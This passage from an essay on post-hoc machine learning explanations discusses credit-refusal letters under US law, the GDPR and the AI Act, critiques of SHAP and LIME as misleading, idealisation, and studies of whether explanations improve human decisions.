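Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. Writing only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. According to the regulation's Official Interpretations, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender can't leave out a principal one. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If a sample form doesn't list the real reason, the lender can't just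 tick the closest one.

But the lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant. So US law requires the lender to name the inputs that mattered, not the steps the model took. The bank with the debt-to-income rule could name debt and income without mentioning the ratio or the 35% limit.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, applied these rules to black-box models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It concludes that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB warns that reconstructed explanations only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

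The regulator had been more relaxed in 2020, when a CFPB blog post emphasised the rules' "built-in flexibility", according to Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), a law firm note. The CFPB later added a disclaimer that the post described the requirements incompletely.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular as official guidance on 12 May 2025, together with 66 other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau complained that much of its guidance went beyond the law or burdened companies, but it didn't criticise this circular's reasoning. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

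The National Consumer Law Center (2025) points out that the withdrawal didn't change the Act, Regulation B or the Official Interpretations. The Center isn't neutral, because it wants consumers' lawyers to keep using the circular's arguments, but it is right about this. Lenders still have to give accurate reasons, though they may face less pressure to do so because the CFPB also announced that it was reducing its own enforcement.

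### One refusal letter

Suppose the lender with the £30,000 income rule refuses someone who earns less than that and lives outside the prosperous postcodes. The lender bases its letter on conditional SHAP, which fills in unknown features from people who share the known ones. The model approves 60% of applicants overall, nobody with an income this low, and 10 of the 400 people in the other postcodes. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the scores are

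income: ½(0 − 0.6) + ½(0 − 0.025) = −0.3125

postcode: ½(0.025 − 0.6) + ½(0 − 0) = −0.2875.

The scores add up to −0.6, and income accounts for 52% of the total. The letter therefore gives two main factors, "your income (52%) and your postcode (48%)", even though the model never uses the postcode.

The table compares this letter with two alternatives. The verdicts are judgements about how the rules would probably apply, since no court has ruled on these letters.

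| Letter | US credit law | GDPR | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 52%, postcode 48% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Income only | Passes | Doubtful | Fails |
| "We would have approved an income of £30,000" | Passes | Probably passes | Fails unless it also gives the system's role |

The first letter fails in the US because the lender didn't score the postcode, and under the GDPR because it misidentifies the data the lender used.

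Marginal SHAP, which ignores the correlation between income and postcode, would give income the full −0.6 and lead to the second letter. That letter is enough in the US, where the lender doesn't have to explain how income counted. It is doubtful whether it is enough under the GDPR, because "income" identifies the data but not the principle the lender applied to it. The third letter states this principle and is the easiest for the applicant to use.

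None of the letters mentions that a model was involved, so none currently satisfies Article 86. Adding one sentence could fix this, but improving the SHAP scores would not.

One query with a different postcode would have exposed this false reason, but real credit models have many more features to check. Repeated SHAP runs can also give different main reasons for the same refusal. A decisive feature can score zero, so the letter might omit a principal reason.

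### "Insincere-by-design"

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that reconstructed explanations often can't do what lawmakers want from them. They call the methods "insincere-by-design" because the methods produce a reason afterward, which may not be the one that led to the decision. Other explanations might also fit the same decision.

In their view, people can't use such an explanation to plan what to do next, learn the actual reasons for the decision, or tell whether anyone deserves blame, which usually depends on why a decision was made. The applicant with the first letter might move house in the mistaken belief that it would improve the next application, or wrongly accuse the lender of discriminating by neighbourhood.

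Nicholson Price, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2025, writes that reconstructed explanations are incomplete by definition. People want them because the model is too complicated to understand, so an explanation simple enough to understand can't fully describe it. Price adds that applicants who compare their explanations may find what look like different rules for different people.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because a simple statement can leave out most of a model and still be true. "We would have approved an income of £30,000" would still be true if the lender's model were a neural network with a billion weights that gave the same answers as the rule. The lender can test the statement by running the model, and the applicant would learn from it what to do. The charge of insincerity is more convincing against a surrogate or a list of scores that nobody has checked.

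Even a true counterfactual can hide a factor the model used. If a model used both income and postcode, the lender could report the income that would have led to approval and never mention the postcode.

Babic and Cohen recommend transparent models where they are suitable, and accept that these will sometimes be less accurate, for example in medicine. They think lawmakers should face this trade-off openly. For credit decisions the trade-off may be small, since transparent models did as well as black boxes in the 2018 credit competition that Rudin cites. Price suggests that for many medical systems we might reasonably prefer better performance to better understanding.

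### When the explainer has something to hide

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) focus more on incentives in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. A developer looking for faults in a model wants the most revealing explanation. A bank that has refused a loan would prefer an explanation that is hard to contest, because it knows the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal.

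Reconstructed explanations are ambiguous, so a bank can often choose a method and settings that produce a convenient answer without lying about its calculations. An outsider would find this hard to detect.

For example, suppose a second lender uses only the postcode. For the same applicant, marginal SHAP attributes the refusal entirely to the postcode, which would look terrible in a refusal letter. Conditional SHAP attributes 52% to the postcode and 48% to income. This is almost the same as the first lender's letter, although the two lenders use entirely different rules.

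Bordt and colleagues don't reject these methods everywhere. They accept that reconstructed explanations have many uses in cooperative settings, including debugging and scientific research.

A regulator could also limit the bank's choices by prescribing the method and its settings in advance. This would stop the second lender from switching to conditional SHAP after seeing the scores, but the regulator would have to prescribe the right version. Requiring conditional SHAP would force both lenders to send misleading letters.

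Another reply is that the interests of banks and applicants aren't completely opposed. A bank makes money from applicants who return with a stronger application, so it has some reason to give useful advice. But it has no such reason to reveal that its model discriminates, and that is when an accurate explanation matters most.

An outside examiner could check the explanation, but Bordt and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They argue that the examiner can at best test whether the explanation is consistent with the decision. In more typical cases the explanation is redundant, and the examiner would do better to test the model's decisions directly. If society isn't willing to give the bank any discretion, they see no solution except to forbid black boxes and use transparent or otherwise constrained models.

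They wrote this while the AI Act was still a draft and before the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling gave authorities and courts a way to obtain protected information. An examiner who could run the second lender's model could expose the rule without SHAP, just by changing the postcode. The applicant can't run that test, so they still depend on the letter.

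## When is a reconstructed explanation useful?

A reconstructed explanation can be useful even if it misdescribes how the model works, as long as its errors are harmless for the purpose at hand and the person using it has some way of knowing where the errors are.

### The rationalisation objection

Babic and Cohen's charge of insincerity is one version of what philosophers call the rationalisation objection:

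1. The explanation comes from a simple model that does a different calculation from the black box.
2. The simple model sometimes gives different outputs from the black box.
3. A model with both of these faults probably can't give anyone much understanding of the black box.
4. So reconstructed explanations probably don't give much understanding.

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher accepted the first two steps and rejected the third, because many scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never interacted. Real molecules do, so the law is never exactly right, but it still helps people understand why a balloon swells as it rises. Philosophers of science call a deliberate distortion like this an idealisation.

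Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, summarises Fleisher's argument that methods such as LIME idealise in the same way as the ideal gas law. They simplify by producing a short linear formula that anyone could work out on paper. They also indicate what doesn't matter. LIME sets the effect of minor features to zero, as the gas law does with interactions between molecules.

Finally, reconstructed explanations isolate one pattern among many. Biologists explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with a model that assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they let biologists separate the benefit of returning favours from everything else that affects bats. LIME similarly ignores large changes to a loan application and focuses on small ones, which the applicant is more likely to be able to make.

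This is a good answer to the general objection. The rule "refuse if debt is above £10,500" doesn't calculate the bank's ratio, but an applicant who earns £30,000 can learn something true from it. But Fleisher defends only what these methods can do in principle, and concedes that they often disagree and that successful uses may be rare.

A bad explanation can also show the signs of a good idealisation. The postcode rule is simple and isolates one pattern, but it ignores income, which is the only feature the lender's model uses.

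### What the reader has to know

Sullivan gives a real example of a distortion that changed the answer. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution in which nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The 5 km limit saved computing time but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed it.

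Physicists can check when the ideal gas law's distortion is harmless by adding terms, one at a time, for the interactions between molecules. These terms hardly change the result at low pressure and high temperature, but at high pressure the law fails and physicists use a different equation.

Sullivan suggests a similar check for explanations, which is to remove the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the black box's decision stays the same. If b is the black box, X is the full set of features and Y is any group of supposedly irrelevant ones, the explanation passes when

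b(X − Y) = b(X).

The postcode rule fails this check because it treats income as irrelevant, even though cutting an approved applicant's income to £20,000 leads to a refusal. The letter that attributed 52% of a refusal to income and 48% to postcode passes because it treats neither as irrelevant. To catch its error, we also have to find the smallest set of features that determines the decision, which is income alone. Someone has to repeat the check for each decision, and "removing" a feature raises the problem of what to put in its place, as it does with SHAP. In 2024 Sullivan knew of no experimental test of this kind.

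Even a harmless distortion can mislead people who don't know about it. Sullivan points out that the gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it idealises, whereas many people who receive explanations of machine learning models know little about how the models work. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) make the same objection in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. They think approximations can be extremely useful to experts, but only if the user knows where they are accurate, where they fail and where their behaviour is uncertain. A refused applicant who is given a bar chart lacks this knowledge of the bank's model, unlike an engineer using Newtonian physics.

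Defenders mostly accept this condition. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) welcomes the comparison with scientific models but also requires users to know where an explanation fails. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) calls this knowledge "awareness of departure" and adds that transparent models are approximations too, because they simplify the world. That is true but doesn't help the applicant much, because a rule list that the bank uses is the real reason for the refusal, even though it may oversimplify why people fail to repay loans.

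A few extra words can sometimes make an explanation's limits clear. For example, the rule about debts above £10,500 becomes accurate if the bank adds "at your present income of £30,000".

### From the model to the world

Many researchers use these explanations to learn about the world rather than about a model. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% treated the scores as facts about the data. One of these papers claimed that its SHAP scores showed what actually drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

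Ragodos and colleagues tested this practice on simulated data, where they knew the true effect of each feature. The conditions were favourable, with linear effects, independent features and accurate models. Even so, the scores typically didn't match the true effects, and often had the wrong sign.

This can happen even with a perfect model and exact scores. In the invented example below, a model correctly predicts that guests' satisfaction rises by 3 points for each extra point of cleanliness and by 1 for each extra point of friendliness. Each feature's SHAP score is its effect per point multiplied by the hotel's distance from the average for that feature.

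| | Effect of one extra point | This hotel | Average hotel | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness | +3 | 3.5 | 4 | −1.5 |
| Friendliness of staff | +1 | 5 | 3 | +2 |

The cleanliness score of −1.5 means that this hotel's guests are less satisfied because it is dirtier than average. A manager who read the scores as effects would wrongly conclude that cleanliness puts guests off and that friendliness matters more. Dividing each score by the hotel's distance from the average recovers the true effects, 3 and 1. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction also helps with less tidy models, as does averaging the scores of several accurate models, but neither removes the problem. They recommend using the scores to propose hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means.

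*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that better explanations wouldn't remove the need for such tests. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. But a reliable model with a faithful explanation may still not reach its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes.

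Oh and Jin discuss networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray confirmed this, because it changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. But the markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

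Testing at more hospitals can't expose a false cue that predicts the disease at every hospital. If sick patients always lie in a different position from healthy ones, a network that detects the position will make the same predictions as one that detects the disease. Researchers could tell the two networks apart by testing them on a sick patient lying in the healthy patients' position, but they would have to arrange such a case using what they know about the disease.

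The argument also applies to process analyses. A complete account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 could be true of Haiku but not of people. Oh and Jin conclude that an explanation can at most suggest how something might work, and that even this needs support from outside the model.

Nick Oh had earlier defended reconstructed explanations in science, including in *Position* (2024). Oh argued there that human experts also give reasons that don't match what they paid attention to, and that we trust them because of their record. Explanations of models can similarly contribute to knowledge if researchers state their limits and test what they suggest. This is compatible with the 2026 argument, since both require outside evidence. But the comparison with experts proves less than it seems to, because a doctor's record of correct diagnoses is a reason to trust the next diagnosis, not the doctor's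 account of how they reached it.

### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Experts may know more than applicants about the limits of an explanation, but they can still misread it. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists and machine learning practitioners look for six problems the researchers had planted in a study of people's incomes. Five participants used SHAP, and six used a transparent model with a plot for each feature.

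On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems. In one case, the researchers changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model associated that age with unusually high income. Only four people noticed anything odd. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Participants nevertheless rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

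Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Some saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score meant on a plot for a single case. People who used the transparent model read their plots more accurately than people who used SHAP. Nobody in either study worked without a tool, so we can't tell whether the tools did more good than harm.

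Being able to read a model in full doesn't necessarily help people catch its mistakes either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, everyone saw the same predictions, but the model appeared to use two or eight features, and its formula was visible or hidden.

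People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more likely to follow its predictions when that would have helped. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted those who saw the formula from the odd layout. In a later experiment, a warning that the layout was unusual essentially eliminated the difference.

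Newer studies have mixed results. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* examined 3,735 cases of people working with AI and found that explanations based on Shapley values made analysts more confident without improving their performance. If that confidence leads analysts to check the model less, these explanations are worse than none.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that the results are mixed because an explanation can improve a decision only if it adds something useful to what the person already knows. In one of the two earlier experiments it reanalyses, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and all three types of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations gave them little they couldn't work out themselves. Researchers could estimate in advance how much explanations might help by testing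 how well people do without them.

The clearest recent improvement comes from *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which people judged whether an AI had written a text. The researchers trained a simulator on human decisions and used it to train a language model to write more helpful explanations.

| What people saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
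| Text only | 50.2% |
| Text with one of five other kinds of explanation | 51.2–55.2% |
| Text with an explanation trained on human decisions | 63.8% |

When the simulator learned from a language model's decisions instead, people's accuracy was only 55.2%. A language model that read the untrained explanations was right 76.4% of the time, while people did about as well as chance. So developers can't assume an explanation that helps another AI will also help a person.

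These results measure how helpful the explanations are, not how faithfully they describe what the model did. A teacher who only wants to know whether an AI wrote an essay may not mind an unfaithful explanation, but a student accused of cheating because a detector flagged their essay needs to know what the detector relied on.

Some experiments can't show whether faithfulness matters, because the explanations they test don't describe any real model. In the first round of *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the researchers chose the AI's suggestions about which students would drop out, making 11 of the 15 correct, and then produced explanations to fit them. The second round used a real model, with explanations from SHAP. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) directly tests whether more accurate explanations improve people's understanding.

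Explanations may also affect how fairly people decide. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus explanations based on definitions of fairness. The explanations made the decisions fairer. The participants came from an online recruitment platform, so the effect on real parole boards could differ.

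### Which explanation suits which purpose?

For each common purpose, the table lists the kind of explanation that seems most suitable, given the evidence so far, and a check that would show whether the explanation is good enough.

| Purpose | Suitable explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs | Heat maps, LIME or SHAP, as a source of suspicions | Change the suspected cue and see whether the output changes |
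| Auditing for discrimination | Direct queries and comparisons between groups | Let the auditor choose the cases, and repeat the tests on new ones |
| Advising an applicant | A counterfactual | Run the changed application through the model |
| Establishing how a model works | A process analysis | Change the internal parts and try to rule out rival accounts |
| Establishing how the world works | Any of these, as a source of hypotheses | Run an experiment on the thing itself |

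Reconstructed explanations are easiest to use for finding bugs, because a false suspicion wastes only the time it takes to check. A heat map led researchers to suspect the horse classifier's fault, and they confirmed it by editing the pictures. It is harder to know which bugs an explanation has missed. A team can estimate this by planting some, as Kaur and colleagues did, but finding every planted bug wouldn't show that the team could find other kinds.

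An audit for discrimination needs more than one test. The second lender uses only the postcode. If 70% of one ethnic group and 40% of another live in prosperous postcodes, the lender approves 70% of the first group and 40% of the second, even though changing the ethnicity on an application never changes the decision. Comparing approval rates reveals the gap, and submitting queries with different postcodes reveals its cause. Neither test shows whether the gap is justified.

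SHAP scores can help an auditor decide which of several hundred features to vary first, but the auditor shouldn't skip a feature just because its score is low, since a decisive feature can score zero. The lender shouldn't choose the explanation, because law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study trusted a model that used race when the explanation left race out.

A single query shows only that one exact change would work, but applicants often overshoot. In the earlier example of model A, a rise of one income level helped the applicant, but a rise of two did harm. The lender should therefore also test changes larger than the one it recommends, and changes that tend to happen together. For example, someone who gets a higher salary by changing employers will also have spent less time in the job. The advice holds only while the lender keeps the same model.

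People who want to establish a mechanism need to specify whether they mean one in the model or one in the world, because the two require different tests. Suppose SHAP scores suggest that a gene affects how leukaemia cells respond to a drug. Researchers can test whether the model relies on the gene by changing its value in the data, but to find out whether the gene affects the cells' response, they have to disable it in living cells and give them the drug.
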